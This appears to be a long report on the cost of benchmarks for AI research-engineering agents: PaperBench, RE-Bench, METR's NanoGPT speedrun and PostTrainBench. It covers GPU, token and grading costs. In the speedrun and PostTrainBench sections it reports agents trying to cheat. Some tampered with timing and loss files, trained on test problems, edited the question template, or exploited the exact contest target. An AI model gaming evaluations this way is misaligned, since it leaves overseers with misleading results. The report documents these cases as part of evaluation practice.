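o1 wrote a good deal of correct code but rarely got the experiments to run, and in 12 hours it reproduced practically no results. The additional 24 hours did nothing for the code. They may have helped a little with execution, but the standard errors there are 1.5 and 1.1 points, so this could be chance. An evaluator who cares only about the code could have stopped o1 much earlier, which is the main argument for shorter runs in Code-Dev.

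### What Code-Dev drops and what it saves

In Code-Dev, nobody re-executes the submission, and the judge grades only the 3,674 Code Development criteria. The agent doesn't need a GPU, because its score doesn't depend on whether the code runs. With IterativeAgent, o1 scored 43.4%, almost exactly its score on the same criteria in the full benchmark, so Code-Dev seems to measure code development faithfully.

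Grading the code-only version costs $10 per paper, or $200 for a pass over all 20 papers, which is about 85% less than grading the full PaperBench. The code-only version has only 56% fewer criteria, so each criterion also costs less to grade, at about 5 cents instead of 16.

The larger saving would come from shorter runs, which Starace and colleagues expect because the agent doesn't have to wait for experiments. If the runs took half as long, o1's tokens would cost $4,000 and a pass would cost $4,200, about $5,480 less than the full benchmark. Almost three quarters of that saving, $4,000, depends on the shorter runs, while $1,120 comes from grading and $363 from the GPUs. If the runs still took 12 hours, a pass would cost $8,200, or 15% less than the full version.

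With IterativeAgent, the evaluator decides how long a run lasts, since the agent works until its time is up. A six-hour limit should cut the token cost by roughly half. The effect on the score is uncertain, but o1's early plateau suggests that the score wouldn't fall by much. Agents from 2026 that keep improving late into a run, as some do on MLE-bench, could lose more from a short limit than o1 would.

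Dropping the GPU saves little money, but it makes the benchmark easier to set up for people without GPU machines. Some agents still run their code. *ReproAgent*, a system from 2026, installs the required packages and runs short tests in a sandbox so that it can fix errors before the judge grades the code.

The price of all this is that Code-Dev says little about the full benchmark. For o1, the correlation between the two scores is r = 0.48. The correlation coefficient r is 1 when one score rises in a perfect straight line with the other, and 0 when there is no linear relationship. Its square gives the share of the variation in one score that the other can account for, which here is 23%. Starace and colleagues also give the line that fits the scores best:

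PaperBench score = 0.45 × Code-Dev score + 0.05

For o1's average of 43.4%, the line predicts 24.5%, and the actual score was 24.4%. This close match is expected, because a line fitted in the usual way always passes through the averages of the data. The low correlation means the scores scatter widely around the line. An agent may write most of the code for a paper correctly and still fail to run it because of one missing file.

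The correlation also covers only o1, so it doesn't show whether Code-Dev would rank different agents in the same order as the full benchmark, which is what most users want to know. Starace and colleagues recommend Code-Dev only as a noisy first indication.

### Five papers and one hour

Some later users found even Code-Dev too expensive to run in full. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) tests whether agents replicate papers better when they can consult a library of working code from related papers, called xKG. It uses only the five papers in the official "lite" subset of Code-Dev, citing lack of funding. BasicAgent and IterativeAgent had one hour per paper. A third scaffold, PaperCoder, follows a fixed sequence of steps to turn a paper into code.

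The five papers together have 590 Code Development criteria, 16% of the total. The experiment tests three scaffolds with two models, each with and without the library, and reports the best of three attempts on every paper, which makes 180 runs. Grading them would cost $1,800 at the average price of $10, and probably less because these rubrics are shorter than average. Grading 180 runs of the full benchmark with o3-mini would cost $11,880. If 12 hours of o1's tokens cost $400, one hour would cost about $33, but the experiment used o3-mini and the open model DeepSeek-R1.

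With only five papers, a single one can change the average considerably. For BasicAgent with o3-mini, the library raised the average score by 6.7 points, but one paper improved by 24.3 points and the other four by an average of 2.3. The paper with the large gain also has the fewest Code Development criteria in the benchmark, 36, so a few of the judge's verdicts can shift its score noticeably. The library raised the average score in all six combinations of scaffold and model, which is some evidence that the effect is real, but the sample is too small to show how large it is.

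These best-of-three scores can't be compared directly with o1's 43.4%, which is a mean over passes.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *ReproAgent*, kept all 20 papers but ran fewer repeats to save money. Their agent extracts a list of requirements from the paper, plans which file should fulfil each one, and checks the finished code against the list. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it scored 73.7% on Code-Dev, against 73.5% for the rival DeepCode and 45.1% for PaperCoder. They tested four versions of the agent with one run per paper. Grading those 80 runs would cost $800 at Starace and colleagues' price.

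Two more passes for each version would add $1,600 for grading, plus the agent's tokens. Without them, ReproAgent's 0.2-point lead over DeepCode could easily be chance. o1's score on Code-Dev had a standard error of 0.8 points. If that comes from three passes, single passes typically differed from the mean by about 1.4 points, seven times ReproAgent's lead. The lead over PaperCoder is far too large to be explained by variation between passes, but Hu and colleagues took the competing scores from other publications, where the agents had different models and time limits.

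### The full benchmark in 2026

By 2026 the agent's share of the cost had fallen sharply. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran the full benchmark with a 24-hour limit and one H20 GPU per run. Its own agent, AiScientist, divides the work between specialist agents that share plans, code and experiment logs through files. The paper compared AiScientist with BasicAgent and IterativeAgent, using Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the open model GLM-5, and with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

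In *CLEAR*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) later tested an agent that turns the paper into a detailed specification before writing any code. Claude Opus 4.6 plans, and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes the code. Both groups used GPT-5.4 as the judge.

| Agent | Model | Score | Agent cost per paper | Agent cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BasicAgent | GLM-5 | 22.6% | $4.90 | $98 |
| BasicAgent | Gemini 3 Flash | 19.3% | $6.25 | $125 |
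| CLEAR | Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | $7.91 | $158 |
| AiScientist | GLM-5 | 33.7% | $12.20 | $244 |
| AiScientist | Gemini 3 Flash | 30.5% | $15.67 | $313 |
| IterativeAgent | Gemini 3 Flash | 20.6% | $27.44 | $549 |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 29.5% | $33.05 | $661 |
| IterativeAgent | GLM-5 | 22.4% | $54.90 | $1,098 |

The costs appear to cover only the agents' tokens. The most expensive agent costs less than a seventh of the $400 for o1, despite having twice the time limit. The scores are not comparable with those from 2025 because the judge is different.

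In 2025, forcing o1 to keep working raised its score from 13.2% to 24.4%. With GLM-5, however, IterativeAgent costs eleven times as much as BasicAgent and scores slightly lower. AiScientist costs $12.20 and scores about 11 points higher than either. At least for these models, how the agent organizes its work now seems to matter more than whether it uses all its time.

A model with cheaper tokens can still cost more to run. When Liu and colleagues replaced both Claude models in CLEAR with GLM-5, the cost per paper rose from $7.91 to $11.95 and the score fell to 26.4%. GLM-5 cost about $4 per million tokens, compared with $14 for the Claude models, but it used 3 million tokens per paper instead of 564,000.

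For the other agents, Liu and colleagues list the same scores and costs as Chen and colleagues, down to the cent, so they evidently reused the published results. They ran CLEAR on an A800 instead of an H20, so the two experiments weren't run side by side on the same hardware, but the comparison is still useful for costs of this size.

Grading has not become cheaper at the same rate. Chen and colleagues write that a full evaluation costs about $832 with GPT-5.4 as the judge. They don't itemize this sum, but it most likely covers grading alone, because they give it directly after naming the judge and it matches none of the agents' totals. That would be $41.60 per paper, compared with $66 in 2025. For AiScientist with GLM-5, the judge would then cost more than three times as much as the agent.

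The GPU also matters more. A 24-hour limit allows up to 480 H20-hours per pass, which would cost $720 even at the A10's price of $1.50 an hour. That is about three times what AiScientist's tokens cost with GLM-5. If every run took the full 24 hours, the pass would cost around $1,800 in total, compared with $9,700 for o1 in 2025. Grading and hardware would make up 86% of the $1,800.

Chen and colleagues say the $832 limits how often they can repeat the benchmark. They ran MLE-bench Lite three times and report the spread, but they give PaperBench scores without an error margin. Each modified version of an agent that is tested also needs grading. Testing three versions of CLEAR on all 20 papers cost Liu and colleagues about $600 in agent tokens. If their judge cost as much as Chen and colleagues', grading the three versions cost almost $2,500.

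With AiScientist running on GLM-5, Code-Dev's main savings would no longer come from shorter runs. Taking half as long was supposed to save $4,000 per pass, but halving AiScientist's token cost would save only $122. Cutting the $832 by 85%, as Code-Dev did with o3-mini, would save about $700, and doing without the GPU could save about another $700.

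## RE-Bench and METR's NanoGPT runs

MLE-bench and PaperBench give each run one modest GPU. Some research engineering needs several large GPUs at once, and METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has run two evaluations of such work. RE-Bench, from 2024, gives agents and human experts the same seven tasks, the same machines and the same number of hours. In July 2026, METR reported on agents that could each spend up to $10,000 working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

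### The seven environments of RE-Bench

In a December 2024 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, Neev Parikh of METR describes the tasks, which METR calls environments. In one, the agent rewrites a small program that runs directly on the GPU to make it faster, and in another it reduces the running time of a fine-tuning script without changing the model the script produces.

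In three environments, the agent tries to lower the loss, which measures a language model's prediction errors. In one, the agent uses small training runs to predict the best settings for a much larger one. In another, it builds a language model without common operations such as division. In the third, it repairs a model whose word representations are scrambled.

In the last two, the agent tries to get better answers from an existing model. In one, it fine-tunes GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, to answer questions. In the other, it writes the prompts and scaffold that help GPT-3.5 solve contest problems in the programming language Rust.

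Ordinary code scores the results in most environments. In the GPT-2 environment, a much larger language model chooses between the fine-tuned model's answers and baseline answers. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and 1 means the agent matched the task's designer, who typically spent several days to a week on a solution. Agents and humans can both check their score while they work.

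### GPU-hours and tokens for one pass

Hugging Face lists one pass of RE-Bench at $140 to $840. The range comes from seven environments, a limit of eight hours and one to six H100s per environment:

7 × 8 × 1 = 56 H100-hours, which cost $140 at $2.50 an hour

7 × 8 × 6 = 336 H100-hours, which cost $840

Both figures are maximums, and they assume that all seven environments have the same number of GPUs, either one or six. In a real pass, the number varies. Parikh says that the Rust environment needs no GPU and that several others have one, two or four, but he doesn't say how many environments have each number. If two environments had one GPU, two had two, one had four and one had six, a pass would take 128 H100-hours and cost $320.

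Sources disagree about RE-Bench's hardware requirements. Garikaparthi and colleagues list it at 640 GB of GPU memory, the memory of eight 80 GB H100s, and cite it as a benchmark that is hard to reproduce because it needs so much compute. The difference probably comes from the setup in Parikh's account, in which an environment may have up to eight GPUs but the most demanding one can run on six. If every environment used eight GPUs, a pass would take 448 H100-hours and cost $1,120.

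These figures exclude tokens. The RE-Bench paper, as the interviewer quotes it to Parikh, says an average eight-hour run in the 2024 experiments used 29 million input tokens and 0.5 million output tokens and cost $123. Garikaparthi and colleagues give the same $123 as the benchmark's budget, so their comparison leaves out GPU costs. Adding GPU and token costs gives a more realistic total, though it still omits the cost of the judge in the GPT-2 environment.

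| Cost of one pass | One H100 everywhere | The mix above | Six H100s everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-hours (maximum) | 56 | 128 | 336 |
| GPUs | $140 | $320 | $840 |
| Agent's tokens (2024 average) | $861 | $861 | $861 |
| Total | $1,001 | $1,181 | $1,701 |

With 2024 models, tokens cost slightly more than GPUs, even when every environment had six H100s. The $123 is an average over several models, and a single model could cost much less or much more.

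A human expert received about $1,855 on average for the same eight hours, roughly 15 times the agent's token cost. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) reports 71 human runs by 61 people. At $1,855 each, those runs would have cost about $131,700, plus up to $8,520 for GPUs. Evaluators who compare their agent with the published human scores don't have to pay for the human runs again.

### Best-of-k: many short attempts and one score

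METR's best-of-k method splits an agent's time budget, such as eight hours, into k separate attempts, each on a fresh copy of the environment, and counts only the best one. For DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, METR used 30-minute attempts, so budgets of one, two and four hours allowed two, four and eight attempts. The best attempt length depends on the model and its scaffold. o1-preview did better with two-hour attempts, and the later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with 30-minute ones.

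Splitting the time this way doesn't change the GPU bill, because sixteen half-hour attempts use as much GPU time as one eight-hour attempt. But Parikh told The Cognitive Revolution that the sixteen attempts scored much higher. The 2024 models made progress within minutes and then tended to get stuck on their first idea, so starting over helped more than extra hours.

METR estimates the average best-of-k score by repeatedly drawing k attempts at random from all the attempts it has and averaging the best score from each draw. Suppose three attempts scored 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. A single attempt then scores 0.4 on average. The three possible pairs have best scores of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.8, so best-of-two scores 0.63. METR calculates human scores for budgets over eight hours in the same way, so the 32-hour score is the best of eight-hour attempts by four different experts. Garikaparthi and colleagues probably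 took the "8–32 hours" they list for RE-Bench from these budgets.

The evaluator must pay for all k attempts, because nobody knows which is best until all have finished. Choosing the best attempt is fair in RE-Bench because the agent sees its score and could make the choice itself, whereas in MLE-bench the choice requires the hidden answers. The exception in RE-Bench is the environment about predicting the settings of a training run. METR left it out of the DeepSeek-V3 evaluation because best-of-k would have rewarded lucky guesses.

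METR's staff expected further attempts to stop raising scores soon. According to joelbkr in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs*, a blog post by METR staff, scores in the early data seemed to level off slightly between 12 and 20 attempts. When METR collected more data, however, scores kept rising. The post argues from this that many benchmarks give agents too small a budget.

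The rise looks steady only on a chart where each step to the right doubles the time, so each gain of the same size costs twice as much as the previous one. If the first doubling takes a six-GPU environment from one hour to two, it adds $15 in GPU time. The sixth doubling, from 32 hours to 64, adds $480.

At 64 hours, the best agents of 2024 averaged about 0.6, close to the human experts' average of 0.64 after eight hours. If the average token cost applies, those 64 hours cost $984 in tokens and $160 to $960 in GPU time, depending on the environment, for a total of $1,144 to $1,944. An expert's eight hours cost $1,875 to $1,975, including GPUs. The agents therefore cost less than the experts and scored slightly lower, but they saved only about $30 in an environment with six H100s.

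A model with cheaper tokens can also use more GPU time. DeepSeek-V3 needed 16 hours to do about as well as o1 did in one. In an environment with six H100s, that raises the GPU cost from $15 to $240, so DeepSeek-V3 would save money only if its tokens for the whole run cost over $225 less than o1's.

Agents have since become much better at RE-Bench, at least under pass-or-fail scoring. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* compiles results from METR's published logs, in which o1-preview succeeds 1% of the time, GPT-5 38%, Claude Opus 4.5 62% and Claude Opus 4.6 97%. Many evaluators can still afford to run the benchmark once, but pass-or-fail scoring leaves little room to measure improvement beyond Opus 4.6. Continuous scoring may leave more, since an agent can score above 1.

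### The NanoGPT speedrun with 32 H100s

The speedrun has no such apparent ceiling. Contestants train a language model until its loss on a fixed sample of web text falls to 3.28. They must use eight H100s but can change almost anything about the training. The record time fell from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026, after 82 successive records by 38 contributors. METR (2026) counts four recent records that the contest credits to AI agents.

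The agents started from record 78, whose training run takes 85.56 seconds on eight H100s. One such run uses 0.19 GPU-hours and costs 48 cents at the reference price, not counting the time to load and compile the code. The expense comes from running thousands of these experiments.

METR tested six models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, with one run each. Each run could last up to five days and cost up to $10,000 in tokens and GPUs combined. The agent had continuous access to four machines with eight H100s each and could launch experiments on all of them at once. The scaffold pushed it to keep working until it reached a large token limit.

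Using 32 H100s for five days takes 3,840 GPU-hours. METR rented the machines from Modal, a cloud company, and doesn't give the hourly price. At $2.50 an hour, the GPUs would cost $9,600, which is nearly the whole budget. At the $4.50 that Nebius now charges on demand, they would cost $17,280. Experiment compute was 70–90% of the cost in most runs, which means $7,000 to $9,000 for GPUs and $1,000 to $3,000 for tokens in a run that reached $10,000.

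An eight-hour run on RE-Bench uses at most 48 H100-hours and costs roughly $140 to $240, including tokens, so a $10,000 run on the speedrun costs 40 to 70 times as much. The six speedrun runs together cost at most $60,000. METR tracked the spending within each run and plotted the agent's progress against it.

METR calls its set-up, which gives the agent four machines, "likely inefficient". An earlier version gave the agent only one machine with eight GPUs. Having four reduced waiting, let the agent use its tokens about twice as fast, and seemed to make its experiments slightly more ambitious, but also gave it little reason to economize.

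GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the training code, mostly by adjusting the same few settings. If the agent had timed each version eight times, the training itself would have cost about $2,500 at the reference price. If its run cost close to $10,000, most of the GPU spending probably went to something else, such as compiling code or waiting for the next experiment.

### Forty re-runs per solution

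Training times vary slightly even when the code is identical, so an agent that tries hundreds of versions and keeps the fastest will find an "improvement" even if none of them is really faster. Best-of-k has this weakness whenever the score is noisy.

Averaging over n runs reduces the noise by a factor of √n. METR told the agents to explore ideas with a few runs and confirm promising ones with eight, which cuts the noise to about 35% of that in a single run. METR later re-ran solutions at least 40 times, which cuts it to about 16% or less. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had both seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared in these re-runs.

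Re-running one solution 40 times costs about $19 in training time. METR re-ran every solution that claimed progress, plus the three best intermediate solutions from every $500 of spending. An agent that spends $10,000 can have up to 60 of these intermediate solutions. Re-running each one 40 times takes 2,400 training runs and costs about $1,140, or around $6,800 for six agents. METR doesn't say whether its $10,000 limit covers the re-runs, but it probably doesn't, since they came after the agents' runs.

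METR also paid for runs it couldn't use as evidence. In some, agents started from record 12, from November 2024, but their training data turned out to include later records. In one run, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements", starting with the idea behind record 14. Other early agents tried to cheat, so METR moved the timer and the loss calculation into files the agent couldn't edit. The published figures don't include the cost of this preliminary work.

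### The expenditure horizon

RE-Bench mostly compares agents and humans after equal amounts of time. It also compares them by cost, but leaves out experiment compute. For the NanoGPT speedrun, METR proposes a measure in dollars, the expenditure horizon, which counts the agent's GPUs as well as its tokens. It is the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

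Let A(x) be the percentage by which the agent has sped up training after spending x dollars, and let c be what a human needs to spend for each 1%. The expenditure horizon H is the point where

A(H) = H / c

Suppose humans need to spend $2,500 for each 1% improvement, and an agent gains 1% from its first $1,000 and nothing from further spending. The agent's horizon is $2,500, because humans match its gain at that amount. The horizon can therefore be much larger than the amount the agent spent productively.

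METR estimates that each 1% improvement in the speedrun time takes about $2,500 of human labor. Two prolific contributors recalled spending about 142 hours on six records that together improved the time by 9.8%, or 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the work behind each record from its code and discussion, and got around 16 hours per 1% after correcting for the model's tendency to guess too low. At $150 an hour, this comes to $2,400, which METR rounds up to $2,500.

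On this basis, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 have horizons of $0, and the other four models have horizons between $600 and $3,300. METR also calculated the horizons of the two best models using a lower and a higher human cost. Dividing each horizon by the human cost gives the agent's speedup at the point where the human catches up.

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: speedup there | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: speedup there |
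|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

The horizon depends heavily on how much it costs humans to achieve a 1% speedup. If the cost is $1,000 instead of $2,500, Opus 4.8's horizon falls by 96%. If it is $10,000, the horizon is more than four times as long as at $2,500, although the agent has barely improved. The $14,400 figure exceeds the agent's budget, so it is presumably based on the assumption that further spending would have gained nothing.

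The later spending bought little additional speedup. GPT-5.5 had gained 0.92% after $2,300 and 0.94% after $9,400, so the extra $7,100 bought 0.02 points, which could be a rounding error. An evaluator who needed only the horizon at $2,500 per 1% could have stopped both agents around the time the human caught up, after spending $5,600 in total instead of up to $20,000. The risk of stopping then is that an agent might have made a large discovery later and overtaken the human again.

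METR argues that a more efficient set-up would make the runs cheaper without changing the horizons much. This is right if a human needs $2,500 per 1%. Even if Opus 4.8 had reached its 1.44% for free, its horizon would rise only from $3,300 to $3,600, and GPT-5.5's from $2,300 to $2,350. But if a human needs only $1,000 per 1%, efficiency matters a great deal, because Opus 4.8's horizon could rise from $120 to as much as $1,440.

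Running an agent twice wouldn't necessarily double the gain either. METR compares optimization to picking apples: an agent that can reach only the low branches soon picks them bare, leaving little for a second run. The speedrun's maintainer described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs", though he praised one of GPT-5.5's changes to how the data is loaded. He would accept changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The rest exploited the contest's exact target, for example by freezing part of the model when the loss was almost low enough.

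### What human contributors spent on GPUs

The two contributors METR interviewed hold 25 of the 82 records. Each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs in total, which averages $240 to $320 per record across the two. One mostly used a free A100 from Google Colab, a service for running code in the browser. The other worked mainly on a single H100 rented at the spot price, and a sponsor paid for much of the rest. One of them said the bottleneck was ideas, not compute. They also said contributors commonly move to a full eight-GPU machine only for the final experiments.

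GPUs accounted for $7,000 to $9,000 of a $10,000 agent run, about as much as both contributors together spent on 25 records. The best agents produced improvements of 1% to 1.5%, which METR equates to one or two human contributions, so the agents' GPU cost per contribution was at least ten times that of the human contributors.

For the human contributors, labour is the larger expense. The six records discussed in the interviews took an average of 24 hours each, or $3,600 at METR's wage. The contributors spent much of that time looking for a promising idea before they ran many experiments, while the agents mostly searched by running experiments.

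METR leaves GPUs out of the human cost, which makes humans look slightly cheaper than they are. Since the six records improved the time by 1.6% on average, GPUs would add roughly $150 to $200 to the $2,500 cost of each 1% improvement. The estimate of working hours is a bigger source of uncertainty. METR doesn't count the roughly 500 hours one contributor spent over the year thinking about the speedrun and discussing it with others. Spread over his 18 records, this time would add 28 hours to each, which would roughly double the labour cost and lengthen the agents' horizons.

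Newer models could do better. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* notes that the experiment doesn't include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. Halving the price of tokens would cut the cost of most runs by only 5–15%. An agent that chose its experiments more carefully could save far more.

With one run per model, it's also hard to say how much of the difference between models is luck. METR's error margins cover the noise in training times but not the chance that the same agent would find different ideas on a second attempt. Opus 4.8's lead of $1,000 over GPT-5.5 could come from a single lucky discovery. Repeating all six runs once would cost up to another $60,000.

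## PostTrainBench: equal GPU time, very different API bills

In METR's speedrun, each agent decided how to split its budget between GPUs and tokens. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives every agent the same hardware for the same time, so the largest differences in cost come from tokens. It tests whether agents can do post-training, which turns a base model into a useful assistant. A base model is a language model that has learned to continue text but often fails to follow instructions or answer in the right format.

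In each run, the agent gets one base model and one test, and has 10 hours on one H100 to raise the model's score on that test. It gets no training data or starter code, but it can search the web and measure its progress with a scoring script. It may not train on the test's questions or submit a different model.

PostTrainBench uses four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters each, and seven tests. The tests cover competition maths (AIME 2025), school maths (GSM8K), graduate-level science (GPQA), Python programming (HumanEval), calling software functions correctly (BFCL), creative writing and health advice. A pass covers all 28 model-test pairs.

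The overall score is a weighted average over the tests. Each test's weight is proportional to

1 / (score of the official assistants − score of the base models)

where the official assistants are the versions of the same four models that their developers post-trained. Their average is 29.2% on AIME and 85.0% on BFCL, while the base models get 1.7% and 1.5%. AIME therefore counts about three times as much as BFCL. Overall, the base models score 7.5% and the official assistants 51.1%.

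### 280 H100-hours per pass

One pass uses at most 280 H100-hours, or 10 hours for each of 28 pairs. Rank and colleagues assume an H100 rents for $2.50 to $3 an hour and estimate a cost of up to about $30 per pair and $840 per pass. At the reference price of $2.50, a pair costs up to $25 and a pass up to $700. At Nebius's current on-demand price of $4.50, a pass would cost up to $1,260.

These rental costs are hypothetical. According to aisa-group's *PostTrainBench* code repository, the software is written for the group's internal cluster, and support for rented machines is still to come. Anyone who wants to rent GPUs may have to adapt it first.

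Scoring the finished models adds a little GPU time. Under the repository's guidelines for contributors, a new test should take no more than about 15 minutes on an H100. If the existing tests take that long, scoring all 28 models adds seven H100-hours, or $17.50. GPT-5-mini grades the writing and health answers, and another agent reads the code from each run to look for cheating. Rank and colleagues don't say what the grading or the code review costs.

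### One run for $4.62

Rank and colleagues describe one run in detail. Claude Opus 4.5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold, had to train the base model Gemma-3-4B to write Python functions. Gemma initially solved none of a sample of 20 problems. The agent found 203,178 training examples and began a training job that would have taken almost 15 hours, well over its limit. The job timed out after 5 hours and 43 minutes, when it was 38% complete.

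With less than four hours left, the agent trained on 20,000 examples and reached 28.7%, then on 30,000 and reached 37.3%. The run lasted 9 hours and 20 minutes, took 104 turns and cost $4.62 in API charges. The GPU time was worth about $23, including $14 for the job that timed out. An agent uses few tokens while it waits for a model to train, which helps explain the small API bill for such a long run.

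### What "per run" means in the cost list

Rank and colleagues list API costs "per run" without defining the term. They give about $420 for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. If this covers all 28 pairs, the average is $15 per pair, and the run above was a cheap one. If it covers a single pair, the run above cost about a ninetieth of the average, which is hard to believe, and one pass over all 28 pairs with the most expensive model would have cost more than $25,000.

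Elsewhere, a "run" means one base model paired with one test. The project page, PostTrainBench, describes it that way, and the paper counts 84 runs for Claude Opus 4.6, which is three passes of 28. But the figures in the cost list only make sense if they cover a full pass, so the table below treats them that way.

### API cost and score

The table shows the listed API costs and each agent's score. The last column adds $700 for the maximum GPU time. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI are the model developers' own scaffolds, while OpenCode is an open-source scaffold that works with models from many companies.

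| Model | Scaffold | Score | API cost per pass | API plus maximum GPU cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.2% | $600–750 | $1,300–1,450 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenCode | 21.6% | $225–310 | $925–1,010 |
| GPT-5.2 | Codex CLI | 21.4% | under $35 | under $735 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | Codex CLI | 19.7% | under $35 | under $735 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | OpenCode | 17.3% | $250 | $950 |
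| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | 17.1% | $420 | $1,120 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | OpenCode | 14.9% | $225–310 | $925–1,010 |
| GLM-5 | OpenCode | 13.9% | $170 | $870 |
| Kimi K2.5 | OpenCode | 10.3% | under $35 | under $735 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Code | 9.9% | $85 | $785 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | OpenCode | 7.7% | under $35 | under $735 |
| Qwen3 Max | Claude Code | 7.4% | $910 | $1,610 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | OpenCode | 7.2% | under $35 | under $735 |

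The highest API bill is at least 26 times the lowest, but with the maximum GPU cost included, the most expensive pass costs only a little over twice as much as the cheapest. Someone testing GPT-5.2 would save far more from a discount on GPUs than from the same percentage discount on tokens. For Opus 4.6, the two discounts would save about the same amount.

Spending more on the API doesn't reliably lead to a higher score. Opus 4.6 cost at least 17 times as much in tokens as GPT-5.2 and scored 1.8 points higher. The standard deviations over three passes are 1.8 points for Opus 4.6 and 2.4 for GPT-5.2, so that lead could easily be due to chance.

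Across the 13 rows, the correlation between API cost and score is about r = 0.09, if we take the middle of each range and count "under $35" as $35. Without Qwen3 Max, r rises to about 0.57, so among the other agents, the more expensive ones tended to score higher. There are many exceptions, and 12 rows are too few for a precise estimate.

Qwen3 Max had the highest API bill and scored slightly below the untrained base models. Many of its runs ended after 30 minutes to three hours without producing a usable model. Rank and colleagues don't explain why such short runs cost so much.

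Opus 4.5 cost $170 less in OpenCode than in Claude Code and scored about the same. The similarity in scores is less certain than the saving, because Opus 4.5 made only one pass in OpenCode and its passes in Claude Code had a standard deviation of 4.5 points. The choice of scaffold made a much clearer difference to GPT-5.1 Codex Max's score, which was 19.7% in Codex CLI and 7.7% in OpenCode. It cost less than $35 in each.

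Without any training, the base models score 18.1% when given a few worked examples in the prompt, which is more than either version of Opus 4.5 achieved.

The cost list leaves out some agents, including GPT-5.3 Codex. According to the repository, which includes instructions for running subscription-only agents, this model was available only through a ChatGPT Pro subscription. Subscribers pay a flat fee, so there may be no API bill to report. The cost of one pass then depends on how many passes fit within the subscription's usage limits.

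### Agents that stop before ten hours

The $700 is the cost if every run lasts ten hours, but most agents stop well before that. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically finished within two to three hours. With runs that short, a pass takes 56 to 84 H100-hours and would cost $140 to $210.

Rank and colleagues give exact average times for two models they tested at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model generates before it acts. Multiplying each average by 28 gives an estimate of the GPU time a pass actually took.

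| Model and effort | Average run | Tokens per run | H100-hours per pass | GPU cost per pass | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max, low | 3 h 45 min | 1.1 million | 105 | $262 | 15.5% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max, medium | 4 h 3 min | 1.0 million | 113 | $284 | 19.7% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max, high | 5 h 29 min | 1.9 million | 154 | $384 | 17.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, medium | 53 min | 10.6 million | 25 | $62 | 13.8% |
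| GPT-5.3 Codex, high | 1 h 39 min | 29.1 million | 46 | $116 | 17.8% |

GPT-5.3 Codex at medium effort used less than a tenth of its available GPU time, but this saves money only if the machine doesn't sit idle afterward.

At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.3 Codex used 2.8 times as many tokens as at medium effort and scored four points more. The same change made GPT-5.1 Codex Max use almost twice as many tokens, but it scored 2.5 points less. Rank and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.1 Codex Max filled its context window more often and lost information when it had to compress its record of earlier work. Chance is another possible explanation, given how few passes there were.

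PostTrainBench also tested agents with different time limits. After one hour, agents averaged 10–12%, compared with 7.5% for the base models. Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, so a five-hour limit would have halved its maximum GPU cost to $350 with little effect on its score. GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to ten hours. A trial with a 20-hour limit was abandoned because agents often stopped before ten hours.

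Within each scaffold, agents that ran longer tended to score higher. This doesn't prove that the extra time raised their scores, since better agents may also be more persistent. The project page now has separate entries for versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 that someone told to continue whenever they stopped early. This uses more of the ten hours, but it pushes the GPU cost towards the maximum and requires a person to keep checking on the runs.

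### Three passes for leading agents

The paper's results cover 22 agents, each a combination of a model and a scaffold. Ten agents have three passes and the other twelve have only one, which Rank and colleagues attribute to the cost of compute. The 42 passes contain 1,176 runs and used at most 11,760 H100-hours, worth $29,400 at the reference price. Two more passes for each of the twelve agents with one pass would have added at most $16,800 in GPU costs, plus the cost of tokens.

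The repeats matter because scores on some tests vary widely between runs. GPT-5.2 averaged 52.5% on BFCL with a standard deviation of 40.8 points. BFCL has the smallest weight of the seven tests, but a swing that large still moves the overall score by about three points, more than the gap between the first- and third-ranked agents.

Cheating wastes money too, because a run gets the base model's score if the judge detects cheating. Opus 4.6 received 12 flags in 84 runs, mostly for training on HumanEval problems. If each flag belongs to a different run, one run in seven received only the base model's score. At $21 to $27 in tokens and up to $25 in GPU time per run, those 12 runs cost up to about $620. In March 2026, the team repeated some runs for five agents after finding that agents had edited the template that formats the questions. It is unclear whether the published costs include the repeated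 runs.

### Later results and their set-ups

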